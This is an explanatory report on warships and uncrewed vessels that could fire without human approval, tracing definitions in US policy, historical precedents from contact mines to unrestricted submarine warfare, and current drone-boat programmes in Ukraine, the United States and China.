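# Warships that fire without human approval: would one side's choice decide a naval conflict, and must others follow?

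## What does it mean for a warship to fire without human approval?

A warship fires without human approval when its sensors and software pick a target and release a weapon at it, and no person has authorised that particular attack. Navies have used limited versions of this for decades. Since 1980 American warships have carried a gun that can find and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, and sea mines explode with nobody watching. The newer prospect is of armed, uncrewed vessels that would use this ability to attack, far from anyone who could stop them.

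In the most extreme form of the idea, a warship would fire without human approval and attack anything it did not recognise as its own side's. We call this combination unrestricted engagement. Such a vessel is hypothetical, though most of its parts exist.

### One engagement, step by step

The military calls the chain of actions that ends in an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or "kill chain". Both terms appear in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) by Robert Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense until 2017. An example can show where a person fits in this sequence. An armed vessel is patrolling off a coast at night when another ship comes into radar range.

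1. Detect. The radar picks up an echo 25 kilometres away. Software has done this unaided for a long time and it is not controversial.
2. Track. Software joins successive echoes into a track, which gives the contact's course and speed. Aegis, the combination of radar, computers and missiles at the centre of American cruisers and destroyers, can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). No crew could plot that by hand.
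3. Identify. Someone or something now has to settle what the echo is and whose it is. The evidence might be a transponder broadcast, a shape in an infrared camera, the way the ship is moving, or an answer to a radio call. Any of it can be missing or faked. A person can do this work, or check the software's suggestion, or play no part.
4. Decide. Even an enemy ship is not always a target. It may be surrendering, or it may be outside the area where the government wants a fight. Human approval belongs at this step: a person considers the contact and authorises the attack before the weapon leaves the launcher.
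5. Fire. Software works out the timing and the aim. On an Aegis ship, as Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, describes it for the US Navy, operators select the weapon and the computers calculate where it should meet its target.
6. Assess. Did the shot hit, and is another one needed? A commander can insist on a fresh approval for the second shot or let the software carry on.

Watermolen writes that Aegis compresses the whole process into seconds. That speed is necessary against a missile flying just below the speed of sound, which covers those 25 kilometres in about 80 seconds. A freighter making 15 knots needs nearly an hour. So the usual reason for taking people out of steps three and four, that they are too slow, depends heavily on how fast the target is moving. Against slow ships, the bigger obstacle is often the radio link to the person, who may be hundreds of miles away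 while an enemy jams the signal.

### In the loop, on the loop

Two phrases dominate the debate. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only after a person approves, while a weapon with a human "on the loop" fires unless a person stops it. If the communications link fails, a vessel with a human in the loop holds its fire. Unless its designers made it stop when it loses contact, a vessel with a human on the loop keeps firing, and its supervisor can no longer stop it.

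There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Most people borrow the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Under the 2023 version, a weapon system is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can pick its own targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon with a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can interrupt it, still counts as autonomous because the weapon picks the target.

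The category below is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only what an operator has selected. Most guided missiles are semi-autonomous because they steer themselves to a target that a person chose. Work distinguishes these weapons from autonomous ones by the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it.

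The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group instead of a single ship. The Department of Defense accepts "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as a group, but not a general class of target or even a specific type. The operator could therefore select "those four frigates," but not "any frigate of that type" or "anything that isn't ours."

It is sometimes unclear whether a human has approved an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves open whether the commander's approval covers tanks that the swarm then hunts down one by one. The same question could arise at sea, since a flotilla can also scatter.

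Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the loop vocabulary. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Horowitz argues that US policy has never required a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding to send the weapon out. Horowitz gives the example of a missile launched into an area where communications have failed. The missile searches for a target with its own image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz considers human judgment present in this case because accountable people authorised the use of force and launched the missile.

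Under this policy, a government can truthfully say that humans remain responsible for the use of force even if no human approves any individual attack. The narrower term "human approval" is therefore useful. It means that a person authorises each attack before the weapon is released.

Whether a weapon needs human approval to fire often depends more on policy than on engineering. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The same drone would be an autonomous weapon if its orders let it attack without that decision, and nobody could tell the difference from a photograph.

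### Uncrewed does not mean autonomous

An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard, but people elsewhere may still make its decisions. George Galdorisi, a retired US Navy captain, complains in AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy* that people treat uncrewed and autonomous as synonyms, when most of the Navy's uncrewed craft are remotely piloted and need a controller's constant attention. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in Ukraine it takes three to six people to put one small attack drone onto its target. It adds that most uncrewed systems drift off course or crash if they lose their radio link.

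Marchant (2026), in *Ships or Munitions*, divides uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) into two very different kinds. Some are ships, as large as a patrol vessel or a small frigate. They carry missiles, sail with the fleet, and need refuelling and repair at sea, and an enemy can sink them with the same anti-ship missiles it would use on a crewed ship. Others are closer to ammunition. Ukraine's Magura and Sea Baby are small, fast boats packed with explosives. An operator steers them into the target by remote control, and they cost less than $300,000 each. The American company Saronic sells a longer-ranged boat, the Corsair, for about $1.2 million. It can travel 1,000 nautical miles, and Marchant thinks adding a warhead would cost little more.

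Marchant compares these boats to mobile mines and accepts that jamming could cut them off from their operators. A jammed boat, Marchant suggests, could navigate to a preset position and find a target with its own sensors, which would be no more autonomy than a mine or a missile already has. The missile comparison seems to understate the boat's autonomy. Someone has usually chosen a missile's target minutes before it arrives, whereas a boat that waits at sea for days and then chooses its own target is much more like a mine.

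Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) are the hardest to keep under human approval because seawater blocks nearly all radio, and sound carries very little data over useful distances. A submerged vehicle that needs approval to fire must surface or raise an antenna, and risk being detected.

### Two choices that people run together

A navy can drop the requirement for human approval without dropping the requirement to identify the target as an enemy, and vice versa.

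| | Attacks only what it has identified as an enemy | Attacks everything it does not recognise as its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Human approval kept** | A remotely piloted attack boat whose operator picks out an enemy warship on the video feed | A crewed submarine with orders to sink every ship in a declared zone; the captain still authorises each torpedo |
| **Human approval dropped** | An automatic close-in gun defending a destroyer | A contact mine; the hypothetical vessel under unrestricted engagement |

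These weapons are imperfect matches for the hypothetical vessel. A close-in gun assesses whether an object threatens the ship, which is a looser test than establishing whose it is. A contact mine is cruder than the vessel because it will sink its owner's ships as readily as anyone else's.

Some mines also belong outside the bottom right-hand corner. Work describes one, CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979. It was anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a homing torpedo when it heard one, with no person involved after the mine was in place. Work rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low because CAPTOR ignored surface ships, no civilian traffic travelled at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

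CAPTOR and the other American autonomous weapons in Work's history hold a library of approved targets and do not attack a contact that matches nothing in it. Unrestricted engagement would reverse this by using a library of friends and treating any contact that matches nothing in it as a target. A ferry with an unfamiliar radar echo would be left alone under the first rule but fired on under the second. Both rules will lead to mistakes, but the first tends to miss enemies, while the second tends to hit strangers and any friend the software fails to recognise.

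### Ship defences that already fire by themselves

The usual precedent for autonomous fire at sea is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it does its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, firing and kill assessment, which is nearly the entire sequence above. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, so a full magazine lasts about 20 seconds.

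A person normally controls the Phalanx gun, but Horowitz explains that the operator switches it to an automatic mode when more threats are coming in than a person can follow. US ships have used Phalanx in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Aegis also has an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm its operators. A crew can quickly take back control, Work notes, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. In both cases, the person approves the use of automatic mode for as long as the raid lasts, rather than each shot.

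Few people object to this, for reasons that apply less well to other weapons. Phalanx is the innermost layer of a ship's defences and covers a small volume of air, where few things have reason to be in wartime. Because it is defensive, the way a target approaches helps to identify it. An object racing straight at a destroyer at close to the speed of sound is very probably a missile, and a missile has nobody aboard. The crew also know what else is in the area, can switch the gun off, and will suffer themselves if they get it wrong.

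American policy follows the same reasoning. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The Department of Defense exempts supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects, not people. The exemption also covers the defence of uncrewed vessels if an operator is supervising.

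The hypothetical vessel has none of these features. It searches a wide area and attacks with nobody aboard. The Pentagon faced a milder version of this problem with LOCAAS, a small loitering missile meant to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles and attack only what matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Work recounts that defence leaders never fielded it, because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A patrol box 50 miles on a side is about 40 times as large as the LOCAAS search area, and a vessel might stay in it for weeks. The forty-odd years of experience with Phalanx therefore provide little evidence about such a weapon.

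### The contest in question

Suppose two naval powers are in conflict. The unrestricted side sends out armed uncrewed vessels under unrestricted engagement. The restrained side may have as many of these vessels and leave its close-in guns on automatic, but a person approves every attack on a ship.

Such a contest would most obviously arise in a blockade, a declared wartime operation that stops all ships from entering or leaving an enemy coast or port. A weapon that attacks everything seems well suited to that aim. It is harder to say whether it would give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning one large enough to settle the outcome whatever the other side then does. That requires much more than winning more of the individual fights.

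Rivals will also be watching. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, and all can end up worse off. If one navy lets its ships fire without human approval and without identifying their targets, does it win, and must the others do the same?

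## What happened when navies attacked without identifying their targets?

No navy has fought a war under unrestricted engagement, but several have come close. A contact mine detonates without human approval and without identifying its target. In both world wars, submarine captains had orders to sink merchant ships on sight, so they seldom needed to know whose ship it was, although a person still approved every torpedo. Governments have also announced sea areas where they might attack any ship.

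These cases are the closest thing to an experiment on the subject. But the effect of changing the rules is hard to isolate, because the navies were also changing their tactics and fleets, and sometimes gaining new enemies, at the same time.

### Contact mines

A contact mine explodes when something heavy bumps into it. *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, a 1909 legal commentary by Higgins, describes two kinds, one anchored below the surface and one left to float. Higgins contrasts both with the observation mine, which explodes only when a person sets it off through an electric cable, and which he considered harmless to peaceful ships.

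Russia and Japan relied heavily on contact mines in their war of 1904–05. They laid 3,000 to 5,000 around the Russian base at Port Arthur, in northern China, according to a navy memorandum attached to the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906). The mines were effective weapons. In April 1904 one sank the Russian flagship *Petropavlovsk*, killing its admiral and 662 of the crew, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. A month later Japan lost the battleships *Hatsuse* and *Yashima* to Russian mines on a single day, as 20th Century Wars' *May 15, 1904* recounts. Japan still won the war, although it had started with only six battleships.

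Mines also destroyed neutral ships. Mooring chains rusted or wore through in winter storms, and the mines drifted into the shipping lanes. The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed off China between 1904 and 1906. Twelve were neutral, including five Chinese ships and four British. In September 1905 an American squadron steamed safely down the Chinese coast. An hour behind it, a merchant steamer on the same course hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, and 16 people died. China's delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1907 estimated that mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, many of them in fishing boats and junks.

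Insurance rates in London reportedly rose. In *Some Questions of International Law Arising from the Russo-Japanese War, Pt. V*, Hershey (1904) wrote that nearly every legal authority he could find condemned the deliberate mining of the open sea. But neutral governments could not tell which navy owed them compensation, because both had laid mines in the same waters. The U.S. Department of State complained that it was impossible to fix responsibility for any particular sinking. Two fleets of unmarked uncrewed vessels could cause the same problem.

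### What the 1907 treaty required

The delegates at The Hague agreed a treaty on contact mines, Hague Convention VIII. Its main rules, which appear in full in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), are these:

- A floating mine must become harmless within an hour of its owner losing control of it.
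- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- Nobody may lay contact mines off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping".
- Navies must take every possible precaution for peaceful ships. If they stop watching a minefield they must announce where it is, "as soon as military exigencies permit".
- Each country must do its utmost to remove its mines when the war ends.

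Higgins thought the treaty very weak. A navy could avoid the ban on mining trade routes by claiming another purpose. The treaty did not stop navies from mining the high seas, and it set no deadline for replacing old mines that stayed live when they broke loose. It applied only if every country in the war had joined it, and Russia did not sign.

Britain had asked for much more, including a ban on using mines to maintain a commercial blockade. Germany's Admiral Siegel objected to keeping mines close to shore, because a country under blockade would want to mine the waters where the blockading fleet lay, perhaps 20 miles out. A proposal to confine anchored mines to coastal waters won by 15 votes to 11, but 18 delegations abstained or stayed away, so it lacked an absolute majority and was left out of the final text.

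*Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) points out that Hague VIII is still the only treaty that deals directly with naval mines. Lawyers have drawn wider principles from it, including that a state must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. An uncrewed vessel that kept attacking after its radio link failed would be hard to reconcile with that principle, though the treaty's wording covers only contact mines and torpedoes.

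Engineers later improved on the treaty with CAPTOR, an American mine that released a homing torpedo. It had enough computing power to identify targets by type, telling the sound of a submarine from that of a surface ship, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*. Each CAPTOR cost about $350,000 at 1985 prices, and the Naval Submarine League notes that its cost and narrow purpose limited it to a few parts of the world. The Navy withdrew it in 2001 and began a similar weapon, Hammerhead, in 2018, Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare* reports. CAPTOR was never tested in war, so Work's low estimate of its risk of mistakes is a judgement about its design.

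### Germany's submarines in 1917

Under the older rules of naval war, a warship had to stop and search an enemy merchant ship and get the crew to safety before sinking it. This was dangerous for a submarine, which is fragile on the surface, especially once Britain began arming its merchant ships. In unrestricted submarine warfare, submarines torpedoed merchant ships without warning.

Germany tried versions of this twice before 1917 and backed down both times. In 1915 a submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. Germany then ordered its submarines to spare passenger vessels, for fear of bringing the United States into the war, according to the National WWI Museum and Memorial. In March 1916 a submarine torpedoed another passenger ship, the *Sussex*. The attack injured three Americans, and the United States again threatened war, according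 to 1914-1918-online.

By 1917 Germany had many more submarines and its leaders decided to take the risk. They calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month could starve Britain within five months, according to HistoryLearning's *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*. (Shipping tonnage usually measures the space inside a ship and not its weight.) The campaign opened on 1 February. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, gives these figures for losses to submarines, along with an "exchange rate", the number of ships sunk for each submarine lost:

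| Month in 1917 | Tons sunk | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 328,391 | |
| February | 520,412 | 53 |
| March | 564,497 | 74 |
| April | 860,334 | 167 |
| May | 616,316 | |
| June | 696,725 | |

Other counts for April differ a little: Herwig gives 841,118 tons, and *1917*, from the French government's Chemins de mémoire, gives 881,000. On any of these figures, the submarine campaign was a remarkable military success. Germany lost nine submarines in three months, two of them to its own mines. About one in four ocean-going ships leaving British ports was being sunk, according to *American Entry into the War April to June 1917* (2024), and new ships were replacing only about a tenth of the lost tonnage.

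The figures from February to June average about 652,000 tons a month, so Germany met its target over the five months. Britain still did not starve. The German planners had misjudged how much loss it could absorb and how it would respond.

The new rule also probably did not cause all the sinkings. In October 1916, when captains were still under some restraint, Germany sank about 393,000 tons, according to figures in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Submarine Blockade* (1917). The April total was a little more than twice that, but Germany had also been adding submarines, so the rule alone probably less than doubled the rate of sinking, even in the best month.

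Britain responded by grouping merchant ships into convoys. The ships had been sailing separately, which gave submarines a steady supply of targets. Thirty ships sailing together are not much easier to find than one, so most submarines found nothing, and those that found a convoy faced its escorts. Regular convoys began in May, and by the end of the year 99% of ships in convoy were crossing the Atlantic safely, according to Timewise Traveller's *The War at Sea*. Total losses fell below 400,000 tons a month after August, by the count in Chemins de mémoire, even though Germany had not softened its rule.

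Germany's submarine campaign at first deterred some neutral shipping, and the cost of sea transport doubled or tripled, which was part of the German plan. But German submarines had also sunk seven American merchant ships by 21 March, and the US Congress declared war on 6 April. Washington had other grievances, including an intercepted German offer of support to Mexico, but Herwig calls the declaration a direct result of the submarine campaign. Roads to the Great War (2014) notes that German leaders had expected it. They were betting that Britain would collapse before American help could matter. Britain did not collapse, and Germany had to fight a second industrial power.

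### The same rule against Japan

On 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The campaign began fairly slowly. In the first year, American submarines sank a little over 10% of the merchant tonnage Japan had at the start of its war with the United States, according to the *United States Strategic Bombing Survey*, an official study of the air war.

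Sallagar (1974), in *Lessons from an Aerial Mining Campaign*, a study for the RAND Corporation, estimates that Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant ships and built or captured another 4.1 million. By late March 1945 only about 1.8 million tons were still afloat, a loss of more than 80%. Allied submarines had sunk well over half of the lost tonnage.

At that point American B-29 bombers began to mine Japan's harbours and straits in Operation Starvation. The mines lay on the bottom in shallow water, and a passing ship could set one off without touching it. They could not identify whose ship it was. The bombers dropped more than 12,000 mines in five months.

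Sallagar estimates that the mining sank or badly damaged between 700,000 and 1.25 million tons of shipping. The range is wide because many Japanese records burned and crews often blamed torpedoes for explosions they could not explain. Even the low figure is more than a third of the fleet that remained. The attackers lost only 15 bombers, and the mining accounted for 5.7% of their command's flights, according to Unrestricted's *May-August 1945*, an online exhibit.

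The mines also idled ships they did not damage. When mines fell near a port, the Japanese usually stopped traffic until they had swept a channel. Traffic into the main industrial ports fell from over 800,000 tons in March to about 250,000 in July. Japan assigned 349 vessels and 20,000 men to clear mines, according to WW2Days' *U.S. Sea Mining Targets Japanese Ships*, but could not keep up.

The mining campaign against Japan is the best evidence that weapons which do not identify their targets can help win a war. Sallagar argues that economic collapse would soon have forced Japan to surrender even without the atomic bombs or an invasion, though historians still dispute this. But the mines finished off a merchant fleet that three years of submarine attack had already wrecked, and the bombers could reach Japan only because American forces had captured islands within range.

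### Why it worked once and failed once

Germany and the United States followed much the same rule. Their outcomes differed mostly because of who else was involved and what the victim could do about its losses.

In 1917 the United States, the largest neutral economy, was trading with Britain, and German submarines kept killing American citizens. By December 1941 nearly every major naval power was in the war. Few neutral ships were sailing to Japan, and no neutral country was both willing and able to help it, so the United States could sink almost anything in Japanese waters with few diplomatic consequences.

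Britain could also replace its ships, slowly at first and then with help from American shipyards. Japan built and seized 4.1 million tons of shipping but lost about twice that much. Britain had regular convoys running a few months after the crisis began, but Japan did not create a unified escort command until November 1943, almost two years into the war. Germany never controlled the surface of the Atlantic, while the United States eventually controlled both the sea and the air around Japan.

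The rule itself does not seem to have decided either war. It increased sinkings in both, but whether those sinkings led to victory depended on the target.

### The London Protocol and the trial of Dönitz

Between the wars, the naval powers tried to make submarines follow the old rules again. The London Protocol of 1936, which Germany joined, forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting everyone aboard in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany's pre-war regulations included the same limits, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, but these did not last long once the fighting started.

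After the war the Allies tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, at Nuremberg. According to the judgment, reproduced on the French history site PHDN, the judges would not convict him for attacking British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, told them to report submarines by radio and ordered them to ram submarines if they could. But the judges found that sinking neutral ships for entering a zone Germany had declared breached the Protocol.

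The judges also rejected the defence that stopping to rescue survivors would have endangered the submarine. They held that a captain who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope".

In view of how Britain and the United States had fought, the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law. Britain had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had led the American fleet in the Pacific, stated in written answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war. PHDN also reproduces this evidence. Dönitz was also convicted of other crimes and received ten years, according to CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*.

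Many people read this as acceptance of the plea that the other side did it too. Dönitz's lawyer had made a subtler argument, quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, that the Americans had acted lawfully and so, by the same reading of the rules, had the Germans. Either way, the prohibition remained in force, but breaking it went unpunished. A government tempted by unrestricted engagement might reasonably conclude that it has much to fear from a court only if its enemy doesn't do the same.

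### Exclusion zones in the Falklands and the Gulf

An exclusion zone seems to avoid the problem of identifying targets, because a government that has warned everyone to stay out can presume that any ship that enters is hostile. Germany used this reasoning in 1917 for the waters around Britain.

Britain used a declared zone more successfully in the Falklands War of 1982. It warned that it would treat any unauthorised ship or aircraft within 200 nautical miles of the islands as hostile. The area was remote, few neutral ships had reason to go there, and the war lasted only ten weeks. The most important sinking happened outside the zone, when the submarine *Conqueror* torpedoed the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people. The crew had identified the ship and London had approved the attack. Argentina's main warships then stayed close to their own coast.

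On the way south, British ships prepared to shoot down a Brazilian passenger jet that they had mistaken for an Argentine reconnaissance plane. Their commander, Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, later described calling off the attack when a last check showed that the aircraft was on an airline route.

The Gulf in the 1980s was much more crowded. During its war with Iran, Iraq declared an exclusion zone around Iran's main oil terminal at Kharg Island, and its pilots fired missiles at large radar contacts, often without seeing what they were. Iran attacked ships trading with Iraq's Arab supporters. The two countries hit more than 400 merchant ships in what became known as the Tanker War. Many tankers were too large to sink easily, and Iran kept exporting by ferrying oil to terminals farther down the Gulf. Fighting disrupted trade in the same waters again in 2026.

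In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles into the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors, while the United States was leaning towards Iraq. Kuwait had asked outside powers for protection, and American warships began escorting its tankers that summer. After one of the escorts struck an Iranian mine in 1988, the United States destroyed or crippled several Iranian warships in a day. Attacks on neutral shipping had drawn in a stronger navy, as they had in 1917.

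### From captains and mines to uncrewed vessels

Much of this would also apply if the attacking vessels were uncrewed. Merchant ships could still sail in convoy, and foreign governments would still object to losing theirs. A country with busy shipyards or friendly land borders could still hold out longer than one without them.

The submarine captains are a poorer match because they could spare a ship if something about it looked wrong, as Woodward spared the airliner, and they could take new orders. When American anger became dangerous in 1915 and again in 1916, Germany told its captains to hold back, and the crisis passed. An autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link cannot receive such an order, so its government might decide to back down but be unable to stop the sinkings for days.

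Mines can't receive new orders either, but they stay roughly where their owner put them unless they break loose. The owner can announce a minefield and keep its own ships away. A vessel that moves and pursues could threaten far more water than a mine, so the warning area would have to be much larger.

A surface vessel, however, is much easier to remove than a mine. Japanese ships waited in port in 1945 because nobody could be sure that a channel was clear, but an enemy can see a patrol boat on radar and shoot at it. Because much of the mines' effect came from being hidden, the 1945 results probably overstate what the same number of uncrewed surface vessels could achieve. Underwater vehicles, which are hard to find and call back, would be a closer match.

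## Which navies and governments are moving towards such ships?

No government has announced that its uncrewed vessels will attack anything they do not recognise, and there is no public evidence that any navy operates them that way. Several countries have armed uncrewed boats, and China is building large underwater vehicles that would spend most of a mission out of radio contact. A person made the decision in every uncrewed-boat attack where the public record shows who decided, but there is no such record for many of the newest systems.

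### Attack boats in combat

According to *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time* (Altman, 2026), the Houthis pioneered the use of explosive uncrewed boats in combat. Iran had developed crude versions earlier, and the technology soon reached the Houthis. In January 2017 one of the Houthis' boats struck a Saudi frigate. The American admiral commanding in the region said afterwards that the boat had been remotely controlled.

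Ukraine has used its remotely piloted boats on a much larger scale, and their attacks helped drive Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of occupied Crimea. According to The Aviationist, some of the boats now carry heat-seeking anti-aircraft missiles. These missiles guide themselves after launch, but an operator decides when to launch them.

In October 2025 Ukraine's security service showed a new version of its Sea Baby uncrewed boat with what it called AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting. A boat that fires without human approval would need software that can tell friendly vessels from others, but "assisted" suggests that a person still makes the decision. Ukraine has fought the most successful campaign yet with uncrewed boats, and it did so with operators in control.

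The United States first used attack boats in combat on 12 July 2026, during its conflict with Iran. Three Corsairs, the model that Marchant thought would be cheap to arm, hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, the country's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. A Corsair is 24 feet long, carries up to 1,000 pounds and travels at about 35 knots. A 25-second video released by the military, partly filmed from one of the boats, shows that boat approaching what looks like a *Ghadir* midget submarine sitting out of the water. The video stops at the explosions, so the damage is unclear.

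The announcement left unclear whether an operator or software steered the boats on their final approach. A maintenance facility does not move, so somebody almost certainly chose it as the target before the boats set out. Even if software steered them the whole way, they would therefore count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, much like a cruise missile. That classification would change if a boat's software had picked out the submarine from everything else at the dock, but there is no published evidence that it did, and an operator watching the video could have done the same.

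The strike does show that small, fairly cheap boats can get deep inside a defended base. It may also show that the American military no longer regards them as experimental. The Aviationist reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, carried out the attack directly rather than through Task Force 59, the unit in Bahrain that tests uncrewed vessels.

### A first deployment and a firing trial

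Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* that in October 2026 the US Navy sent one of its larger drone boats, a medium uncrewed surface vessel, on its first deployment. It reportedly sailed with a carrier strike group, the formation of warships that protects an aircraft carrier. This is a step towards making uncrewed vessels an ordinary part of the fleet, but it reveals little about autonomous attack, because a vessel that stays close to crewed warships has plenty of people within radio range to supervise it.

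A trial by the British company BAE Systems came closer to the subject. BAE fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre fast boat that its Omani builder had not designed to sail without a crew. According to Bahtic (2026), in *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*, the boat carried out two missions:

- On a patrol, it identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and pursued it.
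- In a firing test, a person identified the target as a threat and authorised the attack. The system then aimed a remotely operated gun and fired at that target from about a kilometre away.

BAE said that the system scored direct hits at that distance, while a former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to get within about 500 metres for similar results. The system also used less ammunition. These are a manufacturer's figures from a demonstration, with no enemy shooting back or jamming the radio.

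In this trial, a person approved the target in the automated test too, so human approval did not cause the difference in accuracy. The software was better at holding the gun steady on a fast boat in rough water. A navy could therefore gain much of the benefit of automated gunnery while keeping human approval.

In the trial, the boat found and chased a suspected threat on one mission and shot accurately on the other. Connecting the two without a person in between would probably be easy, at least in a demonstration, but making the identification reliable in a crowded sea would be much harder. BAE says it prepared the system for the demonstration within a few days, so a navy that wanted such boats might not need to design new ones.

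### China's underwater vehicles

China has shown several armed surface drones. The largest, the JARI-USV-A, is about 58 metres long and appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 with launch cells for missiles. Its makers advertise a high degree of autonomy, but that does not establish whether a human would have to approve a shot.

The underwater programme is more unusual. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, testified to a congressional commission that China is testing two designs about 40 metres long, far bigger than anything comparable in the West. The testimony compares them with the largest American vehicle and an Australian one:

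| Vehicle | Length | Range | Speed | Intended uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's extra-extra-large designs | 40 m | 18,500 km | 37 km/h (claimed) | Long-range surveillance, laying mines, launching torpedoes and smaller vehicles |
| Orca (United States) | 26 m | 12,000 km | 15 km/h | Surveillance, laying mines, attacks on ships and submarines |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 12 m | 1,600 km | 13 km/h | Surveillance, strikes, hunting submarines, clearing mines |

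Both Chinese designs were in trials in the South China Sea by autumn 2025. China also paraded smaller vehicles in Beijing that September, including the AJX-002, which is 18 to 20 metres long and could carry mines or torpedoes. In 2024, a Chinese company offered another torpedo carrier, the UUV-300, at an arms fair in Malaysia, but little has emerged about it since.

Horowitz thinks China could end up ahead in fielding such vehicles, because its shipbuilding industry is stronger and it is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. But the evidence is limited, coming mostly from parades, exhibitions and satellite photographs, and Horowitz calls the conclusions tentative.

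None of this material shows what conditions a Chinese vehicle would have to meet before firing a torpedo. It might have to surface and request approval, attack only targets on an approved list, or attack only inside a particular area. A vehicle that only lays mines would not need permission to fire, but its mines would explode without human approval, as mines did in 1904.

Russia's best-known underwater vehicle, Poseidon, is unusual in size and purpose. It is nuclear-powered and about 24 metres long, and it reportedly has a range of 10,000 nautical miles and can carry a nuclear warhead. Analysts usually expect Russia to aim it at coastal cities or fleets, so it provides little evidence of how Russia would patrol a shipping lane.

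### What American policy requires

The United States has published its rules in much more detail than China or Russia. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment and sets conditions that senior officials must check when they review an autonomous weapon.

Before formal development, those officials must confirm that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will stop or request input from an operator if it cannot. The design must account for the risk to anything that is not a target. Lawyers must review the weapon at this stage and again before it enters service.

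A vessel under unrestricted engagement would have great difficulty meeting these conditions. Its main rule is to attack contacts it has not identified, so it could hardly account for the risk to strangers. But Horowitz emphasises that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and puts no limits on research, prototypes or experiments.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive. It would be a stretch to count a boat that searches for targets as a mine, but an official might be tempted to do so, since Marchant compares some attack boats to mobile mines.

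The word "appropriate" is the policy's weak point. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 directive nor its replacement makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who will determine it. Horowitz's view that a commander exercises judgment by sending the weapon out is reasonable for a missile that flies for a few minutes, but less convincing for a vessel that might patrol for weeks, because the traffic around the vessel changes after the commander has made that judgment.

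American officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says a human operator "has always been in the loop" under Directive 3000.09. The directive does not use that phrase, and Horowitz says the omission was deliberate. The official may have meant that people are always responsible for operations, which is true but a much weaker claim. An ally or rival who relied on the statement would expect a person to approve each shot, which the policy does not require.

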